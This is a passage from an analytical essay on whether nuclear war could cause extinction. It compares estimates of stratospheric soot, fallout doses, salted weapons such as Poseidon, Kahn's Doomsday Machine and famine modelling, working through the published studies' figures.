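| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 7.7 g | 0.53 g |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 80% | 28% | 80% |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **3.4 Tg** | **0.013 Tg** | **0.00024 Tg** |

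For the fuel-rich city, the sum is

100 × 13,300,000 m² × 160 kg/m² × 1 × 0.020 × 0.8 ≈ 3.4 billion kg = 3.4 Tg.

The soot yield and the loss of a fifth of the soot to rain are assumptions that Toon and his colleagues have used. The fuel load, which is close to Hamburg's, is one that Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested in 2020. The fuel load for the fuel-poor city comes from a 2018 study by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. The other values for that city are among those the National Academies collected: an older estimate that half of a city's fuel would burn, a soot yield for burning structures, and the share of smoke from Australian wildfires that reached the stratosphere.

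The amount of soot reaching the stratosphere differs between the two cities by a factor of about 260. Fuel accounts for a factor of nearly 18, the share of soot reaching the stratosphere for 2.9, the soot yield for 2.6 and the share of fuel burned for 2. Someone has defended each of the underlying values in print, and the extreme results come from multiplying several high values or several low ones.

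Much of the difference in fuel may depend on which part of a city is under the explosion. Toon's group has estimated fuel from population, at about 11 tonnes per resident. At that rate, a crowded centre with 10,000 people per square kilometre has 110 kilograms of fuel per square metre, near the fuel-rich column, and a spacious suburb with 1,000 has 11, near the fuel-poor one.

South Asian cities raise a further question, because many of their buildings are concrete. Their contents still burn. A survey of homes in Kanpur, in northern India, found an average of about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. If four-storey buildings of that kind covered 40% of the ground, the city would have

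30 × 4 × 0.4 = 48 kg per square metre of land,

just above the threshold for a firestorm. Single-storey buildings would give 12. Neither 9 nor 160 looks right for a whole city of this sort.

### Cities or missile silos

In the last column, the same 100 explosions hit silos surrounded by grass, and everything else stays the same. They put about 240 tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, roughly 14,000 times less than over fuel-rich cities. Even that figure rests on the generous assumption that 80% of the smoke from the grass fires rises as high as smoke from a firestorm. If the share is 28% for both silos and cities, the silos still produce about 150 times less soot than the fuel-poor city. Temperate forest around the silos would raise the total to roughly 4,100 tonnes, which is still only about 0.004 teragrams.

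A real attack on silos would probably start smaller fires than this, because attackers would use surface bursts, which deliver only half to three-quarters as much heat at a given distance as airbursts. But surface bursts would also throw up dust. The large war that the National Academies describe could put 5 to 12.5 Tg of fine dust in the stratosphere, based on the method of a 1985 study. Dust blocks some sunlight, but it is much less able than soot to heat the air and climb higher.

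The choice of targets can matter more than all the disputed numbers about fire combined. It is also the factor that depends most directly on human decisions, though people who choose targets for military reasons may not be thinking about soot. Because counterforce targets can lie beside cities, the label "counterforce" is a poor guide to how much soot a strike would produce.

### Estimates from 1983 to 2019

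The main scenario in the 1983 paper by Sagan, Toon and their colleagues produced about 225 Tg of smoke, of which some 70 Tg was soot. Burning cities and suburbs produced 46 Tg of the soot, but only about 3.5 Tg of that reached the stratosphere. In 1989, Richard Small estimated that attacks on 4,300 target areas in the United States would produce 37 Tg of smoke. Ross writes that government-funded studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of cold but still predicted that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

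Interest faded after the Cold War and returned in 2007, when Robock, Toon and their colleagues began running modern climate models. They found that 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions over cities in India and Pakistan might produce about 5 Tg of soot. The same group later estimated that this soot would lower the average global temperature by about 1.25°C for several years.

For a war between the United States and Russia, the most widely used figure is 150 Tg of soot. In 2019, Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated its effects with a newer climate model and compared the results with a simulation from 2007. In both models, summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Because both simulations began with the soot already high in the air, their agreement is good evidence about what 150 Tg would do to the climate, but not about whether fires would produce that much.

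Toon and Robock's group associates 150 Tg of soot with a war in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each explode over cities. That is more than the roughly 3,570 warheads that Russia and the United States now have deployed, and a little over half of their combined military stockpiles. Present stockpiles are large enough to produce this much soot, but it would take a very large war aimed mainly at cities.

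### The weapons laboratories and the reply

In 2018, Reisner's team at Los Alamos tried to replace assumptions about the fires with a detailed simulation. They modelled one explosion, the spread of its fire and the rise of its smoke, then scaled the result to 100 explosions in India and Pakistan and fed it into a climate model. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it. None of their fire simulations led to nuclear winter.

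The team had no detailed model of how soot forms, so they assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which is a large overestimate. The National Academies point out that with measured soot yields, the effect on the climate would have been negligible. When the team instead assumed 5 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere, they found cooling similar to that in Robock and Toon's work. The two groups disagreed much more about whether the soot would reach that height than about how it would affect the climate once there.

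Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Reisner's team had simulated an unsuitable area. It was a suburban part of Atlanta around a country club, with an average of 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They calculated that the target area within it had only 1.4 kilograms per square metre, less than three times as much as grassland. They argued that a fire with so little fuel could not become a firestorm, so it was unsurprising that it did not lift smoke into the stratosphere.

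The Los Alamos team responded with another simulation, using 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and this time they got a firestorm. Only about a tenth of the fuel burned. They argued that concrete buildings burn poorly and that the blast would bury much of the fuel under rubble. But the simulation covered only a short time, and air may not have got past the outer ring of the fire. A longer run might have burned more of the fuel. The simulation was also too short to capture self-lofting, which typically takes days.

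Wagman's team at Livermore varied the fuel load. With about 10 kilograms per square metre, the smoke stayed low and had no global effect. With 160, all of it burning, much more smoke rose high enough to affect the climate. This is the most useful result from the laboratories, because it shows why the other groups reached opposite conclusions. It doesn't establish how many real targets resemble each case. The team described 100 firestorms from 100 explosions as a worst case, and Nagasaki's fire covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's.

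### How high the smoke would rise

The height of a smoke plume depends on the weather as well as the fuel. In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), Redfern, Lundquist, Toon and colleagues simulated 90-minute fires in different weather, each with 13 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about the load of a forest after heavy logging. These are their results for a fire that started across a circle two kilometres in radius, roughly the area that a Hiroshima-sized bomb would ignite.

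| Weather | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| Dry air, wind of 7.5 m/s | 0.01% | none |
| Dry air, wind of 2.5 m/s | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% humidity, wind of 2.5 m/s | 14.8% | 1.0% |
| 75% humidity, wind of 2.5 m/s | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The stratosphere began at 12 kilometres in these simulations. Reisner's team had used dry air and a wind of six metres per second, both of which limit how high smoke rises. Humidity near the ground averages about 75% worldwide, so the team's dry-air simulations probably understate how high smoke would usually rise.

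Even in the best weather, though, only 7% of the smoke entered the stratosphere directly. A fire twice as wide sent up more smoke in total, but the share fell to 2.6%. High estimates therefore depend on self-lofting to carry up much of the rest. Redfern and colleagues did not model self-lofting. They also left out the gaps between buildings, which would weaken a fire, and the much higher fuel loads of city centres, which would strengthen it.

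Satellites have confirmed self-lofting. They tracked smoke from the 2019–2020 Australian wildfires as it climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. In a model that reproduced this climb, only about 2.5% of the smoke was soot, and the rest was other carbon compounds. Several simulations of nuclear war, however, have treated the smoke as pure soot. According to the National Academies, pure soot would rise extremely fast and stay up longer, so those simulations may exaggerate how long the cold would last.

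The Australian fires also give a rough measure of what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. They released about 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, and about 1.1 Tg, or 15%, got that high. The National Academies' committee allowed for the large errors in both figures and got an average of 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points, which is a range of 1% to 55%. The average also mixes fires of very different strength, because many of them never produced the towering storm clouds that carry smoke upwards.

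Ordinary fires across the world release an estimated 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of soot every year, about as much as some estimates for a war between India and Pakistan. These fires do not collapse the climate because most of their soot stays low and they are spread over months and continents. Total soot production is therefore a poor guide to the climate effect without an estimate of how high the soot rises. This comparison does not rule out a much larger effect from city fires hot enough to push their smoke close to the stratosphere.

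### The National Academies' four wars

The National Academies' committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling in its June 2025 review. The last column below is a rough calculation from the committee's ignition areas, assuming that every explosion is an airburst and that no burned areas overlap.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | City area they could ignite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 38,000 km² |
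| Moderate, United States and China | 400 | 180 | 32,000 km² |
| Regional, India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 270 km² |
| Single warhead | 1 | 0 | none |

The number of warheads used could be a very poor guide to a war's effect on the climate. The moderate war has a fifth as many warheads as the large one but could burn almost as much urban area, because far more of its warheads are aimed in or near cities and many are powerful. The regional war could burn only a fifth as much urban area as the 100 urban explosions in the earlier example.

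The National Academies committee assumed that a country would use about half of its arsenal, because enemy attacks and defences would destroy some weapons, others would fail, and leaders would hold some back. It took this reasoning from a 1985 study, which described it as accurate to within a factor of two. The committee's 2,000 warheads consist of about half of the long-range weapons that New START allowed the two countries to deploy, plus 500 shorter-range ones. That is only about a quarter of the roughly 8,100 warheads in the two military stockpiles. The committee accepted that the true number of warheads used could be more than double its figure, or less than half.

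The National Academies study did no modelling of its own. It did not calculate how much soot its war scenarios would produce, how far temperatures would fall, or any other outcome. Its terms also excluded fallout, so it cannot settle whether a nuclear war could cause extinction. The study was cautious about the climate effects because uncertainty builds up at each step, from the choice of targets to the response of food markets. The National Academies want different research groups to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

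If the large war's 400 urban warheads hit areas with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the urban figure from the 1985 study, and all of it burns, the calculation from earlier in this section gives about 24 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, using Toon's soot yield and rainfall loss. With 14 kilograms per square metre and the other fuel-poor assumptions, it gives about 0.6 Tg. Both figures are illustrative and leave out overlapping fires, fires that spread, and oil depots. Even the higher figure is well below 150 Tg, mostly because four-fifths of the warheads fall outside cities.

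Members of the committee went a little further at a webinar, saying that only the larger scenarios would be likely to put particles in the stratosphere with global effects, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. For smaller wars, they thought it would depend on the circumstances.

### The charge of institutional bias

Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually found that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have usually doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories' funding helps explain this split. They benefit from money spent on forces built for a first strike, and those forces are harder to justify if the climate effects of a first strike would destroy the attacker too.

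Ross also objects that the laboratories have far more resources than the universities, yet university researchers tend to learn about the laboratories' studies only from conferences and publications. He cites a Los Alamos scientist who told the National Academies' committee that research on nuclear winter had implications for national security and that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross thinks the scientist was treating moderate estimates as more objective than severe ones, whatever the evidence showed.

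The complaint about working separately is the strongest part of his case. Joint experiments with agreed fuel loads would have settled more than an exchange of hostile papers. His account of motives is less convincing, because the laboratories' results do not all support the same conclusion. Livermore found a serious effect when the fuel load was high, and Los Alamos chose a soot yield that made the fires it modelled look worse. Defence researchers have not always played down the danger either. Frankel and his co-authors, writing for a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does military research, concluded that the physical consequences of nuclear war have tended to be underestimated.

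Among the university scientists, Robock and Toon have also campaigned against nuclear weapons. Ross accepts that neither side was ever politically neutral and says that criticism of the university scientists is not always dubious. But neither group's motives are evidence of how many kilograms of fuel there are in a square metre of Moscow or Karachi. Suspected bias is a good reason to check the assumptions, and people outside both groups can check most of them.

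The National Academies' review faces a similar charge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for it, and the committee included a Livermore scientist. But the committee also included Susan Solomon of MIT, a leading expert on the ozone layer, and several other university researchers. National Academies reports go through independent review, and this one criticises assumptions on both sides.

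In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff objects that the review would leave the weapons agency in charge of modelling the smoke, using its own secret planning and target lists. Outsiders could not then check the most important numbers. Publishing the assumptions about fuel, fire and smoke would address much of this objection, even if the targets stayed secret.

### Work in progress in 2026

Researchers could obtain some of the missing numbers. Toon discussed what they still need in a lecture at Stanford University in October 2026. In the lecture summary, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he writes that satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel, and that aircraft data from wildfires could improve estimates of how smoke rises. He also writes that nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings in a way that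 would settle its composition, and that no US federal agency has set up a research programme.

A United Nations panel of 21 experts is also reviewing the effects of nuclear war and should report by the end of 2027. China voted for the study, the United States abstained, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it. In November 2026 the panel was still updating the scientific assessment, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

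### The asteroid comparison

Published estimates support Vermeer's claim that nuclear fires would make less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In 2017, Bardeen, Toon and two colleagues modelled the impact with 15,000 Tg of soot, an amount based on traces in rocks of that age. In their simulation, the world was too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year, and the continents cooled by as much as 28°C. Kunio Kaiho and colleagues, who think the soot came from oil-rich rock at the impact site, used much smaller amounts in 2016, roughly 500 to 2,600 Tg.

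The largest common estimate of soot from a nuclear war, 150 Tg, is 1% of Bardeen's figure and between 6% and 30% of Kaiho's. The impact killed about three-quarters of known species, but some birds and mammals survived. Soot was only one of its effects, which makes it harder to say how much darkness and cold contributed to the die-off.

A war that produced 1% as much soot as the asteroid could do more than 1% of the damage, because each added layer of soot can block only part of the light that the other layers let through. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 Tg blocked half of the sunlight. Then 150 Tg would block 87.5%, and the other 14,850 Tg from the asteroid could block no more than the remaining 12.5%.

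## Whether fallout could kill everyone

Fallout can kill people who live far from any target, as soot can, but unlike soot it loses most of its strength within weeks. The heaviest doses come within a few hundred kilometres of the explosion. In 1954, a bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll released 15 megatons, when its planners had expected about 8. About six hours later, according to Atomic Archive, a fine, sandy ash began to fall on a Japanese fishing boat 90 miles downwind and on Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles downwind. The crew and the islanders received heavy doses of radiation, although they were well outside the closed test area.

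### Local and global fallout

A nuclear explosion splits atoms into highly radioactive fragments. In a surface burst, these mix with soil and debris, on the order of 100,000 tonnes per megaton according to SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems. The heavier particles fall within about a day, mostly downwind, as local fallout. Finer particles stay in the air for weeks or years and spread much more widely as global fallout.

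Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson (1986), in *Radioactive Fallout*, estimate that about half of the radioactivity from a surface burst becomes local fallout. A large airburst produces almost no particles heavy enough to fall quickly, so virtually all of its radioactivity becomes global fallout. However, airbursts may deposit somewhat more fallout than the usual models predict. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* compares a modern simulation with official estimates of radioactive iodine from 51 tests in Nevada. The standard assumptions about particle size worked well for tests on the ground or on towers, but underestimated fallout from airbursts.

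Soot is more dangerous the higher it rises, but fallout becomes less dangerous, because radioactive particles in the stratosphere lose most of their activity before they come down. Rain removes most material from the lower atmosphere within a month. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that radioactive material there can give people on the ground about ten times the dose they would get from the same amount in the lower stratosphere. Smaller warheads leave more of their debris in the lower atmosphere. When the team replaced 6,235 warheads in their calculations with 13,250 smaller ones of the same total yield, the global dose roughly doubled.

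### How fast the danger fades

The gray (Gy) is a unit for the radiation energy a body absorbs. According to *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, from the Brown Institute and the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, a dose of 4 Gy within a few days kills about half of the people who receive it, and 8 Gy kills about 99%.

For the first six months, the dose rate from fallout drops about tenfold whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. Suppose that one hour after an explosion the rate outdoors is 10 Gy per hour, which would be an extremely contaminated place. Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, used a standard formula in which the rate falls as *t*^−1.2, where *t* is the time in hours. Adding up the dose from the first hour onwards gives

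total dose = 50 × (1 − *t*^−0.2) Gy.

The last column below is for a basement that cuts the dose to a tenth.

| Time since the explosion | Dose rate outdoors | Total dose outdoors | Total dose in a basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 Gy per hour | 0 | 0 |
| 7 hours | about 1 Gy per hour | 16 Gy | 1.6 Gy |
| 49 hours (2 days) | about 0.1 Gy per hour | 27 Gy | 2.7 Gy |
| 343 hours (2 weeks) | about 0.01 Gy per hour | 34 Gy | 3.4 Gy |

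Nearly half of the two-week dose comes in the first six hours, so people who reach shelter quickly gain the most. Someone outdoors would certainly die, but someone in the basement would have a fair chance, partly because the body can repair some of the damage when a dose is spread over days. Living normally, partly indoors, cuts the dose only to a half or a third, which would be far too small a reduction here. A purpose-built shelter that cut the dose to a hundredth would reduce the total to 0.34 Gy.

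Two weeks of shelter would not be long enough in a place this contaminated, because a person who then stayed outdoors would receive more than 1 Gy in the third week. Most places would be much less contaminated, partly because fallout that travels farther has more time to decay before it lands. Where the dose rate started at 1 Gy per hour, every figure in the table would be ten times lower, and a basement would give enough protection.

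### Attacks on missile silos

An attack on missile silos would probably involve surface bursts, which would have little effect on the climate but would cause very heavy local fallout. American planners have long known that the silos would be targets. In 1978 General Lew Allen, the air force chief of staff, described them as "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet warheads.

Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and his colleagues simulated an attack on all 450 American missile silos, with one 800-kiloton warhead for each. They ran the simulation once for each day of 2021, using that day's real weather. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* reports that radiation sickness would kill 1.4 million people on average if people sheltered for four days. Because of differences in the wind, an attack on 1 July would kill 340,000 and one on 2 December would kill 4.6 million.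 Philippe wrote that more than 300 million people in North America were at risk of lethal fallout, but this counts everyone whom some wind could endanger, and no single attack would reach them all.

Philippe and Stepanov did the same for about 270 silos that China was building in three fields, with two 300-kiloton warheads for each silo. On average, 4.6 million people died with shelter and 18 million without. About 70% of the deaths came from the field at Ordos, some 700 kilometres upwind of Beijing. If the wind blew towards Beijing, about half of the city's 21 million residents could die. On the worst day simulated, 13.9 million people in China died even with shelter.

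These estimates could be much too high or much too low. Different warheads could produce from 0.3 to 2.4 times as much fallout, and newer fuses that explode a warhead slightly above a silo might halve it. The Chinese study also leaves out contaminated food and water. But the average death toll is about 0.4% of the population in the American case and 0.3% in the Chinese one, so even if the true tolls were ten times higher, most people in both countries would survive.

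Philippe and Stepanov call the Chinese deaths "unintended but expected". An attacker who wanted only to destroy missiles would still know that fallout would kill millions of civilians, so those deaths would be neither fully accidental nor fully planned.

### Fallout from a large war

Shapiro and colleagues also estimated that local fallout from a war between the superpowers of the 1980s would expose about 7% of the land in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union to at least 4.5 Gy outdoors within 48 hours. Accounting more carefully for overlapping plumes might triple that share. The area receiving at least a given dose is roughly inversely proportional to the dose, so much more land would receive doses that make people ill without usually killing them. In the United States, 8% of the land would receive at least 4.5 Gy and about 36% at least 1 Gy.

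An earlier study by Harvey modelled 1,000 one-megaton surface bursts on towns and cities, intended as the worst case for the American population. It estimated 160 million deaths, only 16 million of them from fallout, because blast and heat had already killed most of the people in the worst areas. Dangerous fallout covered nearly all of the Northeast but only a few per cent of the Great Plains.

Global fallout reaches everyone, but in much smaller doses. The table compares the team's dose estimates for a war of about 5,000 megatons with a lethal dose.

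| | Dose | Received over |
|---|---|---|
| Kills about half of those exposed | 4 Gy | a few days |
| Northern Hemisphere, average | 0.1–0.2 Gy | 50 years |
| Worst band of latitude (30–50°N) | 0.2–0.6 Gy | 50 years |
| Hot spots where rain brings more down | 0.9–1.2 Gy | 50 years |
| Southern Hemisphere, average | 0.005–0.01 Gy | 50 years |

The global dose estimates are for people who spend all 50 years outdoors. Contaminated food and water might double or triple the doses, but a slow dose does perhaps a tenth to a half as much harm as a fast one. Radiation experts who reviewed the work in Paris in 1984 expected global fallout to raise cancers and genetic damage about 1% above their natural rates. Shapiro and colleagues wrote that their result was far from the picture in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which drifting fallout kills the last people in Australia.

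A war today would probably involve far fewer megatons. The large war that the National Academies proposed for modelling has 390 warheads of one megaton, 660 of 500 kilotons and 950 of 100 kilotons, which makes

390 + 330 + 95 = 815 megatons,

less than a sixth of the older scenario. Even if smaller warheads double the dose per megaton, the average for the Northern Hemisphere would be about 0.05 Gy over 50 years.

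A recent simulation of a smaller war gives a much lower figure. Ananth Ranjithkumar and his colleagues at the University of Exeter modelled 100 explosions of 15 kilotons near the border between Ukraine and Russia. Doses close to the explosions were deadly, and the supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026) estimates that about 170,000 of the region's 30 million people would be exposed to 5 sieverts or more (about 5 Gy for this kind of radiation) if they did not shelter. According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material would eventually settle in the Southern Hemisphere.

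The amounts of caesium-137 are tiny. After ten years, the ground would have at most about 10 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per square metre. Using the team's conversion factors, living on that ground for 50 years would add a dose of about 0.13 millisieverts, less than most people receive from natural sources in three weeks. The team counted only the caesium that stuck to soot, but even ten times that dose would be far below a lethal one.

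The best-documented estimates for a large war are 40 years old. The United Nations study now under way should help, because the proposal for it included radiological effects, according to scientists who supported it, writing in Common Dreams. New work could change the estimates severalfold, but they would have to rise by a factor of 20 or more in the north and several hundred in the south for global fallout to be lethal by itself.

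### Are there too few warheads to irradiate all farmland?

Vermeer gave no dose or calculation when he made this claim in Scientific American, so whether he is right depends on what counts as irradiated.

Suppose first that it means a dose that would kill about half of the people standing in a field for two days. Shapiro and colleagues estimated that a one-megaton surface burst, with half of its energy from splitting atoms, would cover about 720 square kilometres in this way. If all 12,187 warheads were of that size, the total would be

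12,187 × 720 km² ≈ 8.8 million km².

That area is 18% of the world's farmland, which covers about 48 million square kilometres including pasture. It is 55% of the 16 million square kilometres of cropland, a larger share than Vermeer's wording suggests, and overlapping plumes might cover more. But most warheads are much smaller, and with an average of 100 kilotons the total would fall to about 0.9 million square kilometres, or 5.5% of cropland. Even if overlap tripled that area, more than four-fifths of the world's cropland would stay below that dose. The claim is right for lethal doses and present arsenals.

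The answer changes if "irradiated" land means land whose crops exceed peacetime safety limits. Strontium-90, which the body takes up into bone, can push grain over those limits even where radiation doses are far too low to kill a farmer. Shapiro and colleagues cite a calculation that an attack on a nuclear power industry about the size of the United States' in the 1980s would put 60% of the country's grain-growing capacity over the strontium-90 limit. Far fewer than 12,000 warheads might push much of the world's farmland over that limit.

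Exceeding a safety limit matters less for extinction, though, because hungry people would eat the grain and accept a higher risk of cancer, and a population can grow despite more cancer in later life. The lethal radiation in the first calculation also fades, so farmers who had survived in shelters or moved in from elsewhere could return to most of the land.

### Damaged nuclear power stations

A nuclear power station holds much more long-lived radioactive material than a warhead produces. In the first days after a one-megaton explosion at a reactor, the weapon's debris would be the greater danger. Material from the reactor core would match the debris after about five days, and ten years' worth of used fuel would match it after about two months. By then the radiation would be much weaker, so power stations would add more to cancer and the loss of farmland than to radiation sickness.

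Shapiro and colleagues calculated a deliberately extreme case, in which 0.9-megaton surface bursts hit 100 reactors, 100 stores of used fuel and a reprocessing plant. They assumed that each explosion vaporised all the radioactive material and carried it into the cloud, despite steel vessels and concrete walls about a metre thick. The global dose over 50 years roughly tripled, to 0.95 Gy in the worst-affected band of latitude. Extending the attack to every civilian reactor then in the world would have raised that dose to about 2 Gy.

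A dose of that size, along with contaminated food and local hot spots, would be a grave problem in the north for generations. The Southern Hemisphere would receive about a thirtieth as much, or less than 0.1 Gy over 50 years. It is very hard to see how that could cause extinction, even under the most pessimistic assumptions.

A conventional war could also damage a reactor. *Simulation of a Nuclear Fallout Scenario in the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, a study by Perez, Benhassine and colleagues prompted by Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system, examines how a release there could affect people downwind. A single plant could contaminate a region, but it holds a small fraction of the radioactive material in the extreme case above.

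### Salted weapons, from Szilard to Poseidon

Ordinary fallout fades too fast and lands too unevenly to kill everyone. The only way anyone has seriously proposed that fallout could cause extinction is through salted weapons, which someone would have to build for that purpose. These proposed nuclear weapons are meant to increase long-lasting contamination, so that sheltering in a basement for two weeks would no longer be enough.

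The physicist Leo Szilard warned on a University of Chicago radio programme in February 1950 that hydrogen bombs could be made to spread enough radioactive material to kill everyone on Earth. He did not think a government would want that, but he imagined a country about to lose a long war threatening to destroy the world unless its enemy stopped advancing.

Later that year the chemist James Arnold checked Szilard's idea in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He agreed that such weapons might kill most of humanity, but he doubted winds would spread the dust evenly enough to reach everyone. He also thought building them would take a major country many years. A given amount of a substance that stays radioactive for longer gives off its radiation more slowly, so contamination that lasts for years must be present in enormous quantities to kill quickly.

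There have been few public assessments since then, so nobody outside government can confidently rule out extinction from a salted arsenal. If 40% of long-lived material can cross into the Southern Hemisphere, as in the Exeter result, distance would protect people there less from a salted weapon than from ordinary fallout. But as far as outsiders know, no state has ever fielded such a weapon. It would have little military use, since it would poison the attacker and the attacker's allies too.

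Russia's Poseidon torpedo is the weapon people mention most often when discussing whether fallout could kill everyone. Poseidon is a large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In November 2015 Russian television showed a page of the plans, which listed creating wide zones of radioactive contamination among the weapon's aims. Putin announced the programme in March 2018, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had launched a Poseidon from a submarine and started its reactor.

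It is well established that the programme exists and that its stated aim is to contaminate coasts. The only evidence that the test succeeded is Putin's word. Reports of the warhead's yield range from 2 to 100 megatons, and nobody has shown publicly that the warhead is salted. The page shown on television doesn't settle whether it is, because any nuclear explosion close to a coast could contaminate that coast. If ordinary fallout from a burst on land gives lethal doses over 720 square kilometres per megaton, even 100 megatons would do so over only about 72,000 square kilometres, which is the size of Ireland, or 0.05% of the world's land. An explosion in water would spread its fallout differently, but even a few dozen Poseidons could not contaminate the Earth.

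### A device built on purpose and set off by mistake

Szilard's desperate country would still have had to decide to carry out its threat. Kahn's Doomsday Machine, which Ellsberg compared to real arsenals, would have removed that decision. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn described it as buried deep underground and connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. It would go off if the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. The threat would be completely credible because no frightened or merciful person could call it off.

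Kahn did not want anyone to build it. He used it to show that the most frightening deterrent is not the best one. Even if the machine made war less likely, a single failure would kill everyone, and nobody would have a chance to stop it. Suppose that the machine had a one in 1,000 chance each year of going off in error. Over 50 years the chance of extinction would be

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

This is roughly the plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which an American general launches an unauthorized attack and sets off a Soviet doomsday device that his government has never heard of. The nearest real counterpart, the Soviet Perimeter system, was meant to launch ordinary missiles, and by most accounts it kept people involved.

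It is hard to say whether such a disaster would be an accident. The builders meant the machine to be able to kill everyone, but they built it so that they would never have to use it. If a failed sensor set it off, nobody would want anyone to die at that moment, and the builders might have been dead for decades. It is unclear whether this would meet RAND's condition that an actor must be "intentionally seeking" extinction, because the state sought the power to cause extinction and planned to use it under certain conditions, but did not seek extinction itself.

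The distinction between accident and design works better when applied to each decision separately. People could deliberately build a doomsday machine and choose what triggers it, but a false alarm could still set it off. A war begun by mistake with ordinary weapons would probably be much less deadly than the deadliest possible attack, whereas a working doomsday machine would do the same damage whether a false alarm or a deliberate attack triggered it.

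Existing arsenals involve a milder version of the same problem. Governments choose in peacetime where to put silos, how powerful to make warheads and which targets to attack with surface bursts. If a false alarm led to a launch, the launch would be a mistake, but much of the fallout would result from deliberate choices made years earlier.

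## Whether anyone would survive the cold and the famine

Fallout from existing arsenals would leave most of the world's land habitable, so the survival of people who lived through a large war would depend mainly on food. The most detailed estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University, with Robock, Toon and seven other scientists. They started with six amounts of soot already in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 Tg, and estimated how much food each country could still produce. The dispute over soot affects which of the six cases is realistic, but not how a given amount of soot would lead to hunger.

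### From soot to hunger

Xia's team used a climate model to estimate changes in sunlight, temperature and rain. They fed those changes into a model of maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat crops, and changes in the sea into a model of ocean fishing. The average temperature over the world's farmland fell by up to 1.5°C in the 5 Tg case and 14.8°C in the 150 Tg case. For comparison, the planet was about 5°C colder in the last ice age than it is today.

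Calories from crops fell by 7% over the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, by up to 50% with 47 Tg, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Calories from wild sea fish fell less, but these fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories, so fishing could not replace the lost crops.

To estimate deaths from harvests, the team had to assume how people would behave. It assumed that countries would stop trading food and would eat all their stores in the first year. In the version below, people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock, and the animals get the rest. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and everyone else gets nothing. The last column subtracts those who get nothing from the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used data for 2010.

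| Soot | Weapons exploded over cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Still fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
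| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The widely quoted estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion, come from these figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats both estimates.

The two-billion figure needs some care because the 47 Tg case has India and Pakistan exploding 500 weapons over cities, and they had only about 360 between them at the start of 2026. The assumption that trade stops also matters a great deal in the smaller wars. In this model, ending trade would leave about 5% of the world's people without food even with normal harvests and no war. If countries shared food evenly, there would be enough for everyone in the 5 Tg case. If people also ate all the crops now fed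 to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough even in the 47 Tg case.

### Why a food model cannot show extinction

The death toll in Xia's study is the population minus the number of people the remaining food could feed. It could reach 100% only if every country produced no food. In the 150 Tg case, the food available falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65% in India.

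Even a 99% loss leaves some people with enough to eat. Suppose that a country of 100 million people starts with the world average of 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. The share it could still feed is

0.01 × 2,855 ÷ 1,911 ≈ 1.5%,

or 1.5 million people. Whether they could get hold of that food and keep it from everyone else is a question about politics and violence, which a crop model does not address.

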